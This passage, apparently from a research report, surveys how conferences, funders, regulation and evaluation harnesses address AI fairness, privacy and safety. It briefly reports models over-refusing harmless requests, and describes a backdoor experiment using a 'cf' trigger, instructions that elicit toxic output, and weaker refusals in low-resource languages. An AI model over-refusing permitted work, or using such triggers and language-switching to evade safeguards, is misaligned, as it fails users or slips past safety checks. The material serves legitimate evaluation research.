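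A thoughtful statement did not require a new experiment. An author could write that a compressed model might be unfair without measuring its errors by group. Privacy, fairness, robustness and safety were common themes, so many researchers already knew which properties to worry about. On average, a statement used words related to "positive" 4.6 times and words related to "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues see an incentive for authors to play down harms, because the same people judge the statement and the paper.

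NeurIPS set up an ethics review for papers that had strong technical reviews but raised ethical concerns for a reviewer. This review covered a tiny share of the conference's papers, 13 according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). Four were rejected, and seven were accepted on condition that their authors revise the impact section or remove problematic data. NeurIPS did not reject papers solely because of their broader impact statements.

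### A checklist changes what authors report

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced its separate broader impact statement with a checklist, after authors had asked for more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss societal impact. Researchers could then compare papers from before and after the checklist's specific questions appeared.

*The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023) examines NeurIPS papers that collected data from online workers. NeurIPS used a checklist to ask authors to report what they paid these workers and, where applicable, whether an ethics board had approved the study. The table shows the share of papers that disclosed each item.

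| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers using online workers | 24 | 37 | 34 | 48 |
| Payment | 4% | 11% | 12% | 54% |
| Ethics board review | 0% | 0% | 18% | 19% |
| Workers' consent | 0% | 3% | 9% | 17% |
| Workers' demographics | 0% | 11% | 12% | 10% |

Disclosure of payment rose from 4 of 34 papers to 26 of 48 in the checklist's first year, an increase far too large to attribute to chance. A general change in attitudes is also unlikely to explain it, because ICLR introduced a code of ethics the same year without requiring authors to report payment, and disclosures there remained very rare. Hawkins and Mittelstadt's comparison is therefore good evidence that a conference can change what authors report by asking a precise question.

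Disclosure of ethics review barely changed, although it was on the same checklist. One likely reason is that an ethics review takes months of planning before data collection starts, whereas authors already know what they paid and only have to write it down. Testing a new method on another field's measure also takes work before submission, so a checklist question about such tests might have a similarly weak effect. However, some of the papers may not have needed ethics approval, which would also have kept the figure low.

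The effect of the 2020 impact statements is harder to judge. Mentions of ethics review rose from none of 61 papers in 2018 and 2019 to 6 of 34 in 2020, and Hawkins and Mittelstadt suggest that the statements may have helped. But ICLR papers also began to mention ethics review or payment in 2020, before the conference had a code.

From 2020, the main language processing conferences asked authors whether their papers reported details that help other researchers repeat an experiment, such as running time, the number of weights and the spread of results. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses from four conferences and compared them with 50 papers from 2018 that Dodge, Smith and three others had checked by hand for an earlier study. Reporting was higher in the responses than in the 2018 papers for eight of the ten items that appeared in both sets.

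That comparison probably makes the checklist look more effective than it was, because authors answered for themselves. At NeurIPS 2019, authors said they provided code for 38.8% of submissions, but at least one reviewer confirmed this for only 27.7%. Magnusson and colleagues also found little change from one conference to the next after the initial rise. Papers with more "yes" answers were generally accepted more often, but those with all "yes" answers fell below this trend, probably because some of their authors ticked every box without checking.

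Reviewers were divided about the value of such checklists. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that 34% of NeurIPS 2019 reviewers said the answers had helped them evaluate a paper. At two language processing conferences in 2021, 77% of reviewers found them somewhat or very useful. The questions differed, and the 2021 reviewers could choose "somewhat useful" instead of a plain yes or no.

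The language processing checklist has no items on errors by group, privacy or robustness to attack. The 2024 NeurIPS checklist, reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), includes a question on whether a paper discusses positive and negative effects on society. Authors can answer "yes" after writing a paragraph. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) is more critical, arguing that a long checklist leads researchers to treat ethics as bureaucracy. The payment figures show that a checklist can still be useful if its questions concern facts that a reader can verify.

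### What happens after an ethics flag

Reviewers at ICLR can flag a paper for ethics review, and the number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues asked whether these flags change the research in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). ICLR publishes reviews even for rejected papers, so the researchers could read each concern and look for later versions of the project.

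The researchers found 2,498 flagged submissions, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. A search by title, authors and abstract produced 601 likely matches, and they read each pair and kept 446. They then compared the part of each paper that had caused concern with the corresponding part of the new version.

| Change related to the concern | Resubmissions |
|---|---|
| No visible change | 217 |
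| Mainly a change of wording | 153 |
| Changes to both methods and procedures | 57 |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or data access | 14 |
| Mainly methods, such as data or evaluations | 5 |

Methods and procedures did not change in 83% of cases. Only 62 papers, about 14%, changed their methods, the category that would include an added fairness or safety test. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

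The 83% figure could overstate the failure rate. Some flags may have been mistaken, and in 6 of the 25 histories that Nishi and colleagues read closely, the authors already followed the practice in question. The sample also excludes authors who abandoned a project because of a flag and those who fixed the problem and were accepted the first time. But the 17% who changed something may have done so for reasons other than the flag. Comparing flagged papers with similar unflagged ones would help separate these effects.

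The review histories also show that the pressure was weak, since usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern. Nishi and colleagues invited 25 researchers to interviews. Three accepted, and one of them called peer review "really about an editorial process".

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, so that a concern is not lost when the reviewers change. They also suggest an ethics review before authors have finished their experiments. Early review is especially useful for interactions, because adding a fairness test to an experiment under way takes much less work than repeating the experiment a year later. However, it would add a second round of submissions at conferences that already struggle to find enough reviewers.

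### A track for evaluations

Venues can also encourage neglected tests by publishing them without requiring a better model. NeurIPS opened a Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021, when work on data had some difficulty in ordinary review. Among the language processing submissions that Magnusson and colleagues studied, those with newly collected data were accepted at a rate about five percentage points lower than the rest. This comparison cannot show whether reviewers undervalued the work or the papers were weaker.

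For 2026 the organisers renamed it the Evaluations and Datasets track and widened its scope. NeurIPS (2026) invites audits, negative results and critiques of existing tests, and states that a paper need not "beat a baseline". Under these rules, researchers could submit a study showing that a popular pruning method leaves group fairness unchanged. Such results would help correct the literature's bias towards surprising effects.

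The track has also become stricter in some respects. The NeurIPS call for papers makes double-blind review the default and requires working code for papers whose main contribution is a benchmark or software tool. New datasets must come with a description in Croissant, a machine-readable format, with its responsible AI fields filled in. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues warn in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that submissions without this information will be flagged in review.

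Under the new scope, the organisers expect some work that used to go to the main track to fit better in this one. If studies of side effects move here while new methods stay in the main track, someone who invents a compression method may feel even less obliged to test it for fairness. It is too early to tell, because authors received the first decisions under the new rules only in September 2026.

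### A prize for tasks on which larger models do worse

Language models usually improve as they grow, but on some tasks larger models do worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest to find such tasks. The organisers offered up to ten prizes of $5,000, five of $20,000 and one of $100,000, or $250,000 in all. Each entrant submitted a set of test questions, an argument for why the task mattered and a graph of results for GPT-3 models of different sizes. First-round entrants received feedback and results on other models, and could improve their entries for the second round.

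Outsiders could easily take part in the contest because entrants needed a good idea and access to existing models but did not have to train any. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) later reported tests of larger models on eleven of the contest's tasks. On six of them, performance fell with size and then rose again. When the prompt included one worked example, none of the eleven tasks showed plain inverse scaling.

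This shows that an interaction can depend on the range of models tested, though the contest still produced a shared set of tests that other researchers could run straight away. The prizes also went only to strong results, so anyone who found that model size made no difference on an important task had nothing to gain by submitting it. The organizers of a prize for interactions could avoid this by choosing the pairs of methods and properties in advance and rewarding the best measurement, whatever the result.

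### Grants with shared tests

A grant pays for work before anyone knows the result, so it is better suited to expensive experiments. Two US programmes that began in 2019 combined grants with common tests. The defence research agency DARPA ran GARD, in which some teams built defences against attempts to deceive models and others built a shared testbed for attacking those defences. In TrojAI, run by the intelligence research agency IARPA, teams built detectors for backdoors hidden in models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the detectors on models the teams had not seen and published the scores.

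These arrangements addressed the main weakness of earlier research on defences, which was that inventors tested their own work too gently. The arrangements were much less suited to finding a defence's side effects on other properties. A GARD team had to show that its defence withstood attacks, but it did not have to show that the defence protected the privacy of the training data, even though robust training can expose those data.

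The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research in computing, has funded research on fairness and safety through separate programmes. In 2019 it and Amazon committed up to $10 million each to a programme on fairness in AI. A later NSF programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, had a budget of $20 million, partly from Open Philanthropy. It made its first awards, worth $10.9 million, in 2023. Separate programmes make it easier to find expert assessors, but a project on how fairness and safety affect each other may not clearly fit either.

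*Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports on a one-day workshop at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025 that brought together people funded by the safe systems programme and a wider group of AI safety researchers. The programme was originally concerned mostly with robots and control systems, where a collision is clearly a failure. The workshop also considered chatbots and medical advice, where the meaning of "safe" depends more on context. It produced a joint research agenda, though this is a statement of aims and not evidence that anyone's work changed.

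Funding for AI safety grew in 2025. Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical research in 21 areas. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million, in grants of up to £1 million, and sought applicants from fields such as economics and cognitive science as well as computing. Both programmes are too recent to judge their results reliably. To learn whether the programmes join fields, funders could record which subcommunities applicants came from and compare the later work of funded teams with that of teams that narrowly missed funding.

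### Do funders reject proposals that cross fields?

Assessors may mark down joint proposals even when the funder wants them. The best-known evidence is a 2016 study in *Nature* by Lindell Bromham and colleagues, covering 18,476 proposals to an Australian government programme over five years. They used an official tree of disciplines to measure how far apart the research fields listed by applicants were, so two branches of biology counted as closer than biology and law. More interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to be funded, even after the researchers allowed for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution.

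The study included failed proposals but could not compare their quality with that of the successful ones, so it remains possible that assessors were unfair or that interdisciplinary proposals were weaker on average. The result also applies poorly to most interactions in machine learning, because a tree of all disciplines would place pruning and fairness testing very close together.

Ye Sun and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2021 after studying 44,419 grants awarded by British research councils. Researchers who had won grants in several disciplines at first had less influential publications than comparable specialists, but they eventually won more funding. The two findings are compatible because the 2021 sample included only people who had already won grants, which leaves out anyone who gave up after early rejections. A lower chance of winning a first grant may matter more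 to young researchers than better chances later in their careers.

### Machine learning and safety engineering

Safety engineers, who design systems such as aircraft controls whose failure can kill people, have long had their own standards and methods. Open Philanthropy paid for a study of how to bring machine learning into such systems, published as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The committee found that safety engineers and machine learning researchers differ in methods, standards and culture.

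Its main example of their differing expectations compares a leading image classifier, which was right 97% of the time on ImageNet, with a common standard for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times as high. The two rates are not quite comparable, because one wrong label need not cause an accident. The committee therefore does not expect a classifier to meet the standard alone, and expects engineers to add other sensors and safeguards.

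Suppose each of several detectors misses a pedestrian 3% of the time and the system fails only if all of them miss. If their misses were independent, two detectors would both miss 0.09% of the time, and it would take six to get below one in a billion (0.03⁶ ≈ 0.7 × 10⁻⁹). But misses are seldom independent. If fog makes every detector miss at once on one trip in 10,000, adding a seventh does not lower that rate. Engineers therefore need to know when a model fails as well as how often, and average benchmark accuracy measures only how often.

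The National Academies committee, which was concerned with cars and medical robots, observes in its research agenda that machine learning researchers usually evaluate only accuracy on a specific task. It also says that the trade-offs between qualities such as robustness, security and computing speed are poorly understood. This is close to the problem of unmeasured interactions. The agenda relies on the consensus judgement of experts, not on a count of missing experiments.

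One proposal would have benchmark designers divide a task into scenarios, such as clear weather and fog, and record how severe the harm from a mistake would be in each. A model would then have to keep its total risk, the sum of each harm's probability times its severity, below a fixed limit for many different mixtures of scenarios. Excellent performance in clear weather could not make up for poor performance in fog. The same method would work for demographic groups, although the committee does not suggest this.

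The committee limited "safety" to physical harm to people, property and the environment. It left privacy, security in general and fairness to others, but stressed that they also deserve urgent attention. The limit kept the task manageable, but it also meant that an attempt to join two fields left out others. For example, a pedestrian detector that misses darker-skinned people more often is a problem of both physical safety and fairness, and a team following the agenda would need to look for that disparity deliberately.

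### Legal duties to test and retest

Unlike conference rules, the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, binds companies that sell AI systems even if they do not publish research. For "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and medical devices, providers must examine their data for bias and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. One company therefore has to consider, for the same system, properties that separate research fields usually study. The Act does not prescribe a test of how improving one property affects another.

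The Act also requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. Compression may count as a substantial modification, depending, for example, on whether the provider planned for it in the original assessment. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring and from August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

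Separate duties for general-purpose models, such as large language models, began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including by deliberately attacking them, and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies that sign it agree to examine four risks in particular: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to update their safety report if a change to the model seriously undermines the report's conclusions.

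A company that modifies someone else's model can fall outside these duties. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, it normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Quantizing a language model takes a tiny fraction of that. Unless another rule applied to its product, a company could therefore release a quantized version that refuses fewer harmful requests than the original, without having to repeat the original developer's safety tests.

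## Shared evaluation software, 2022 to 2026

A company can repeat safety tests on a quantized model with much less work if the test software already exists. An evaluation harness is shared software that runs many models or methods through many tests in the same way. The first large harnesses for language models mostly measured accuracy. From 2022, researchers released several that also measured properties such as fairness, robustness and privacy.

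### What a harness saves

Suppose researchers want to know how 10 methods affect 8 risks, with one test per risk. If a different team studies each of the 80 pairs, each team writes code that connects one method to one test. With a shared harness, researchers add each method and each test once, in a common format, so 18 pieces of code cover all 80 pairs. Adding an eleventh method then takes one more piece of code instead of eight.

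A harness can also save training time. To tell a real effect from chance, researchers might train five models with each method and compare them with five ordinary models.

| | 80 separate studies | One harness |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of code | 80 | 18 |
| Training runs with a method | 400 | 50 |
| Ordinary training runs | 400 | 5 |
| Tests | 800 | 440 |

The saving in training assumes that one dataset, with group labels for the fairness test, suits all eight tests.

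Combining methods quickly adds back the work that a harness saves. Ten methods form 45 pairs, which would need 225 more training runs and 1,800 more tests. The 120 possible groups of three would need another 600 runs and 4,800 tests. A harness reduces the programming for these experiments but not the computing, and some individual tests need a lot of computing. According to *Amulet*, earlier researchers trained 256 extra models for one membership inference attack.

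Shared tests also make it harder for inventors to test their own defences too gently, as in the GARD programme. In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2020) re-examined two defences against membership inference. The inventors of both defences had trained neural networks to attack them and reported that these attacks did little better than guessing. Song and Mittal used simpler threshold attacks, like those in the 2019 study of robust training.

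| Defence and dataset | Reported attack accuracy | With the simpler attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularization, purchases | 51.6% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial regularization, hospital records | 51.0% | 58.6% |
| MemGuard, locations | 50.1% | 69.1% |
| MemGuard, hospital records | 50.3% | 74.2% |

Adversarial regularization turned out to protect privacy no better than stopping training early. Google's TensorFlow Privacy library later included the attacks that showed this, so anyone proposing a new defence could run them without writing their own.

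### A grid of scenarios and metrics

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, introduced a harness known as HELM. It has 16 core "scenarios", such as answering questions about a story, summarising news or detecting toxic comments. For each scenario, it aims to measure seven properties:

- accuracy;
- calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right;
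- robustness, measured as accuracy after changes such as typing errors;
- fairness, measured as accuracy after changes such as a switch of dialect;
- bias, such as mentioning men more often than women;
- toxicity;
- efficiency.

Liang and colleagues could fill 98 of the 112 cells in the resulting grid. The fairness column is narrower than group fairness, because rewording a question does not show how error rates differ between groups of people. Where a dataset recorded group membership, Liang and colleagues compared groups in a separate analysis.

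Liang and colleagues tested 30 models from 12 organisations. Earlier work had covered about 86 of the 480 combinations of model and core scenario (17.9%), and they raised this to about 461 (96.0%). Part of the increase comes from their choice of scenarios, since developers' earlier tests on other datasets were not counted. But the earlier results were still hard to compare. The original papers on two major models, T5 and one from Anthropic, had no test datasets in common.

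The project took 4,939 runs, about $38,000 in commercial model fees and 19,500 GPU hours. Few teams working on a single pruning method could justify that expense, but with the software available, they could run a small part of the grid.

### How HELM's metrics relate

More accurate models also tended to score higher on robustness and fairness. Liang and colleagues attribute this partly to how the two scores are defined. Both measure how often a model is right after whichever of several changes to the input hurts it most, so a model that rarely answers the original question correctly is unlikely to do well on either.

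Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, but only 60 once they contain typing errors, while model B drops from 50 to 45. Model A has the higher robustness score, although it lost a quarter of its correct answers and model B lost only a tenth. Real models also had large losses. On questions about stories, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA was the third most accurate, but typing errors and similar changes cut its accuracy from 72.6% to 38.9%.

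Models with better fairness scores tended to show more gender bias in the text they generated, with an average correlation above 0.5. In some scenarios, models with less gender bias were more toxic. More accurate models were better calibrated on one test of common-sense reasoning but worse calibrated on a similar test. A developer who measured only one of these properties, or used only one scenario, could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

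These correlations compare different models, so they cannot show how a new training method would affect any one model. For example, the two large models trained to follow instructions were among the top three for accuracy, robustness and fairness. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that such training has broad benefits. That is plausible, but these two models also differed from the others in data and design.

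### DecodingTrust and TrustLLM

In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) assessed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives, including toxicity, stereotypes, privacy and several kinds of robustness. They often tested the same property twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions meant to make the model misbehave. In one test, each model wrote 25 continuations for each of about 1,200 harmless openings.

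| Instructions | Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Openings with a toxic continuation | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| | Average worst toxicity score (0 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Encouraging toxicity | Openings with a toxic continuation | 99% | 100% |
| | Average worst toxicity score (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.91 |

GPT-4 looked slightly safer in the ordinary test but wrote more toxic text when the instructions encouraged it. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 follows instructions more precisely, including harmful ones. If so, the precision that users want also makes the model easier to misuse, and a test with only ordinary instructions would miss this.

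*TrustLLM* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on over 30 datasets covering truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics (recognising right and wrong). More useful models were generally more trustworthy, but some models misclassified harmless requests as harmful and refused them. A test that counted only refusals of harmful requests would reward this mistake, so evaluation software should include both kinds of request.

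*DecodingTrust* and *TrustLLM* mostly compare finished models. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing, calls such frameworks snapshots at a single point in time. The frameworks can show that one model leaks more private data than another, but not which step of its training caused the difference.

### Testing a training method

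Researchers can use the same tests to study a method by running them before and after applying it. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) this way in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, mainly with tests from *DecodingTrust*. RLHF trains a language model towards answers that people prefer, first by fine-tuning it on preferred answers and then by using an algorithm that learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

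Two versions of RLHF were applied to four models, the largest with about 7 billion weights. The training data consisted of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Property | Average change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to recognise immoral acts | 31% lower | both |
| Agreement with stereotypes | 150% higher | fine-tuning |
| Accuracy on a truthfulness test | 25% lower | fine-tuning |
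| Leaks of private information | 12% higher | learning from pairs |
| Toxicity | little change | |

Because each model served as its own comparison, this is much better evidence about RLHF than a ranking of different companies' models. But the first two results may have the same cause. In the stereotype test, a model counts as biased if it answers "yes" when asked whether it agrees with a statement. In the ethics test, the model is asked whether an action is against human morality, and "yes" is always the right answer because all 983 actions are wrong. A model that only became more likely to say "yes" would therefore score as both more biased and more ethical.

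Li and colleagues suggest that RLHF made the models more likely to agree with users, which would explain the rise in stereotypes. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would show whether the models had really become better at telling right from wrong.

### Amulet and the side effects of defences

Asim Waheed and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2023 survey of side effects, built *Amulet* to measure such effects directly. The library covers eight risks: adversarial examples, poisoned training data, model theft, four kinds of privacy attack, and discrimination. Each risk has its own modules for attacks, defences and metrics, although a few are still missing, including a defence designed to stop attackers from inferring a person's attributes.

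The developers wanted a library that covered security, privacy and fairness, used one format throughout, made new modules easy to add, and let users test a defence against risks it was not meant to address. They compared 11 earlier libraries and found that none covered all three areas or supported such tests. Only their own library meets all four criteria, which is to be expected because they chose the criteria themselves. But the comparison does show that the earlier libraries were built along the boundaries between fields.

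Extending a library built for images and tables to handle text took only three new kinds of module. The existing code for DP-SGD, the usual method for private training, then ran unchanged on a Llama model with three billion weights. Waheed and colleagues used this setup to test whether private training also protects against backdoors. They added the word "cf" to some of the 67,349 training sentences, gave those sentences a chosen label, and trained the model to classify sentences as positive or negative. The table shows how often adding "cf" to a new sentence made the model give the chosen label.

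| Poisoned sentences | Ordinary training | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training would seem to stop backdoors if tested with only 67 poisoned sentences, but would seem useless if tested with only 3,367. With 67 poisoned sentences, it reduced accuracy on ordinary sentences from about 96% to 94% at ε = 8 and to 90% at ε = 1.

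DP-SGD limits the influence of each record, so a large group of records can still implant a backdoor in the model. But the privacy guarantee alone does not explain the good result with 67 sentences. Even in its strict form at ε = 1, it would allow 67 records together to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e⁶⁷, which is no limit in practice. Clipping and noise apparently protected the model much better than differential privacy guarantees.

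*Amulet* also reports on two of the 14 combinations for which the 2023 survey had found no study. The first pairs removing outliers from the training data with model theft. With 40% of the census records removed, the model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 77.6%, but a stolen copy still gave the same answer as the original 99% of the time. The second pairs adversarial training with attacks that infer people's race or sex. The attacker's accuracy rose by only about two percentage points on census records and followed no consistent pattern on face photographs.

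Waheed and colleagues also suggest that adversarial training may make models easier to steal, because copies often matched the original more closely as the training became stronger. But they did not report how closely copies matched ordinary models in that experiment. In their outlier experiment, which used the same four datasets, copies of ordinary models matched their originals more closely than copies of adversarially trained models did in 11 of 16 comparisons. The two experiments did not use identical ordinary models, but these figures make the suggestion doubtful.

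The library cannot yet combine two defences that both act during training, such as adversarial training and DP-SGD, so researchers still have to write their own code for many combinations that companies may need.

### Who uses the tools

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released its Language Model Evaluation Harness in 2021, before HELM. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, later used it for a public ranking of open models. The UK's AI Security Institute released its own harness, Inspect, as free software in 2024, so developers can run tests in the same framework that a government evaluator uses.

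Users of a harness choose which tests to run, so they may not test for side effects. In 2022, Liang and colleagues described EleutherAI's harness as a collection of datasets, each with a standard metric, usually accuracy. A team that used it that way would get more comparable accuracy figures but learn little about fairness or privacy.

There is less evidence that harnesses have changed what papers on new methods report. Li and colleagues benefited from existing tests, and other researchers have run *DecodingTrust* on compressed models, but both groups set out to study side effects. It would be stronger evidence if papers introducing compression methods or optimizers routinely reported fairness and privacy alongside accuracy. Repeating Hutchinson and colleagues' count of evaluation practices on papers from 2025 and 2026 would show whether they do.

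### The same test can favour one model

The format in which a harness presents a question can determine which model scores best. Liang and colleagues tried three formats on a multiple-choice science test with Meta's OPT model and a model from Anthropic.

| Format | OPT | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Score each answer separately | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| The same, adjusted for how likely each answer is by itself | 58.6% | 55.8% |
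| Show all the answers together | 30.9% | 69.6% |

The models look equal in the first format and almost 40 points apart in the third. Using the same format for every model therefore doesn't always give a fair comparison. The problem is smaller when researchers compare a model with a modified version of itself, but the modification could still affect how well the model handles a particular format. Researchers can check for this with little effort by running a few formats.

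### Averages and small groups

Average accuracy can also obscure high risk to a few people. Suppose a membership inference attack is right half the time for 900 people, which is no better than guessing, and always right for the other 100. Its average accuracy is 55%, which seems fairly harmless. Song and Mittal found that privacy risk varies widely between individuals, and they recommend reporting a risk score for each record as well as the average.

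HELM contains a similar case for demographic groups. OPT detected toxic comments with almost the same accuracy whether the comments mentioned Black people (51.3%) or White people (50.8%). After small changes to the text, its accuracy fell to 8.8% for the first group and 24.3% for the second. OPT's original accuracy was close to chance, so the drop mostly shows how unstable its guesses were. Even so, the ordinary accuracy figures did not show this difference between the groups.

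To limit costs, HELM uses at most 1,000 test examples per scenario, which may include very few from a small group. A harness can therefore be precise enough to rank models and still miss a substantial harm to a minority. Liang and colleagues published every prompt and answer, so other researchers can regroup the results, but they would need more examples to measure small groups precisely.

### Safety scores and general capability

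If a safety score rises mainly because models are becoming more capable, a developer can present ordinary progress as progress on safety, which critics call "safetywashing". HELM's robustness and fairness scores could be misused this way because they correlate closely with accuracy. *TrustLLM* reports a link between usefulness and trustworthiness, which raises the same concern.

A benefit can be real even if it correlates with capability, since a model that understands misspelled questions is better for people who misspell them. But the correlation makes it hard to tell whether a safety method caused the improvement. Researchers can address this by comparing models of similar accuracy, as Ma and colleagues did with optimizers, or by reporting what share of its correct answers a model loses under attack. Capability also does not improve every safety score. GPT-4 was more capable than GPT-3.5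 but did worse on toxicity when the instructions encouraged toxic output.

### From a score to actual harm

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by the kind of risk each covered.

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks, tested with fixed examples | 170 |
| Expected risks that researchers do not yet fully understand | 33 |
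| Problems documented elsewhere but seldom treated as safety risks | 5 |
| Unforeseen behaviour | 2 |

The third row comes closest to showing a gap between subcommunities. It includes shifts between training data and real conditions, which machine learning researchers have studied for years but safety benchmarks rarely cover. The count may understate such coverage, because each benchmark appears in only one row even if it tests several kinds of risk.

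Yu and colleagues also found that 166 of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. These rates do not measure how often a failure would occur in use or how much harm it would do. Suppose a test has 100 common requests and 100 rare ones. Model A fails on 20 of the common requests and model B on 20 of the rare ones, so both fail 10% of the test. If users make 1,000 of the common requests a day and 10 of the rare ones, model A will fail about 200 times a day and model B about twice. Model B could still be more dangerous if the rare requests concern weapons and the common ones concern insults.

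Yu and colleagues, like the National Academies committee, recommend adding estimates of likelihood and severity. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for those levels. Good estimates would make the scores more useful to a company deciding whether to release a model, but they are hard to obtain. A researcher comparing two pruning methods may not know where people will use the pruned models. A simple failure rate is still useful for checking whether pruning changed the model's behaviour at all.

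Some tests also do not reliably measure the property they are named after. In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-4 usually rejected a statement that gay people have HIV but often agreed with the same statement about women. Wang and colleagues count the agreement as bias. But the statement does not say "all" or "most" women, and some women do have HIV, so a model could agree with it without being biased.

A flaw like this in a shared test misleads every team that uses the test, but one correction helps them all. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established the validity of every dataset in HELM, and they list what the harness leaves out so that others can add it. One large omission in 2022 was languages other than English, though HELM did cover several varieties of English, including African-American English.

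## Safety training tested mainly in English, 2023 to 2026

Language models learn many languages from their training text, so a chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests in English can usually answer in Hindi or Swahili as well. Whether it also refuses in those languages fell between two subcommunities. Researchers who worked on many languages mostly tested skills such as translation and comprehension, while safety researchers mostly wrote their training examples and tests in English. As late as July 2026, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, stated that safety training "rarely occurs in non-English languages".

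### XSafety

In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) introduced XSafety, which they call the first multilingual safety benchmark for language models. It covers ten languages: English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Bengali, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and German. Each language has 2,800 test items, with 200 in each of 14 categories. Seven categories cover topics such as insults, crime and mental health, six use misleading instructions to try to trick the model, and one tests common sense about physical danger.

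The researchers took thirteen of the categories from a Chinese benchmark and removed items tied to Chinese culture. They translated the remaining items with Google Translate and paid professional translators $3,000 to check the results. The translators changed 15.5% of the items in a first round and 3.4% in a second. The researchers scored most answers by translating them into English and asking ChatGPT whether they were safe.

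| Model | Unsafe answers, English | Average, other languages | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.0% | 15.9% | 8.1% (Chinese) | 37.4% (Bengali) |
| PaLM 2 | 10.3% | 18.7% | 14.1% (Russian) | 29.9% (Japanese) |
| Llama 2 | 14.6% | 23.6% | 16.8% (French) | 36.5% (Hindi) |
| Vicuna | 6.0% | 33.4% | 9.4% (French) | 81.6% (Bengali) |

All four models (ChatGPT, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Vicuna) were less safe in every other language than in English. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 9.3 percentage points below PaLM 2's in English, but only 2.8 points below it on average in the other languages. Wenxuan Wang and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 was safer than Vicuna outside English, but Llama 2 did not support Arabic or Bengali, two of Vicuna's three worst languages. Across the seven languages that both models supported, Vicuna's average unsafe rate was 23.2%, slightly lower than Llama 2's.

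ChatGPT's rise from 1.0% to 15.9% probably overstates how much worse it was at refusing in other languages. In a check on eight languages and five categories, human annotators judged 2.3% of its English answers unsafe and an average of 8.5% in the other languages. The automatic scores on the same subset were 2.0% and 10.4%. The check left out Bengali, ChatGPT's worst language, and the annotators were hired for their English, so they probably read translations too. For Llama 2, the gap between English and the other languages was about 15 points in both the human and automatic scores.

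In the common-sense category, where ChatGPT had its highest unsafe rate, the model has to pick out the dangerous option from a list, so a wrong answer shows poor understanding rather than a failure to refuse.

The study appeared in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Researchers measured this interaction quickly compared with the earlier cases. The translation check required little effort, but correcting the problem has taken much longer than measuring it.

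### Why refusals may not carry over

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-4 the same harmful requests in nine high-resource languages and nine low-resource ones, which have little digital text. At most 2% of the relevant answers were harmful in any high-resource language, compared with 25% to 38% in the low-resource ones.

They then tracked the gap through the training of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The table shows the share of relevant answers that were harmful, averaged over five languages of each kind.

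| Version of the model | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
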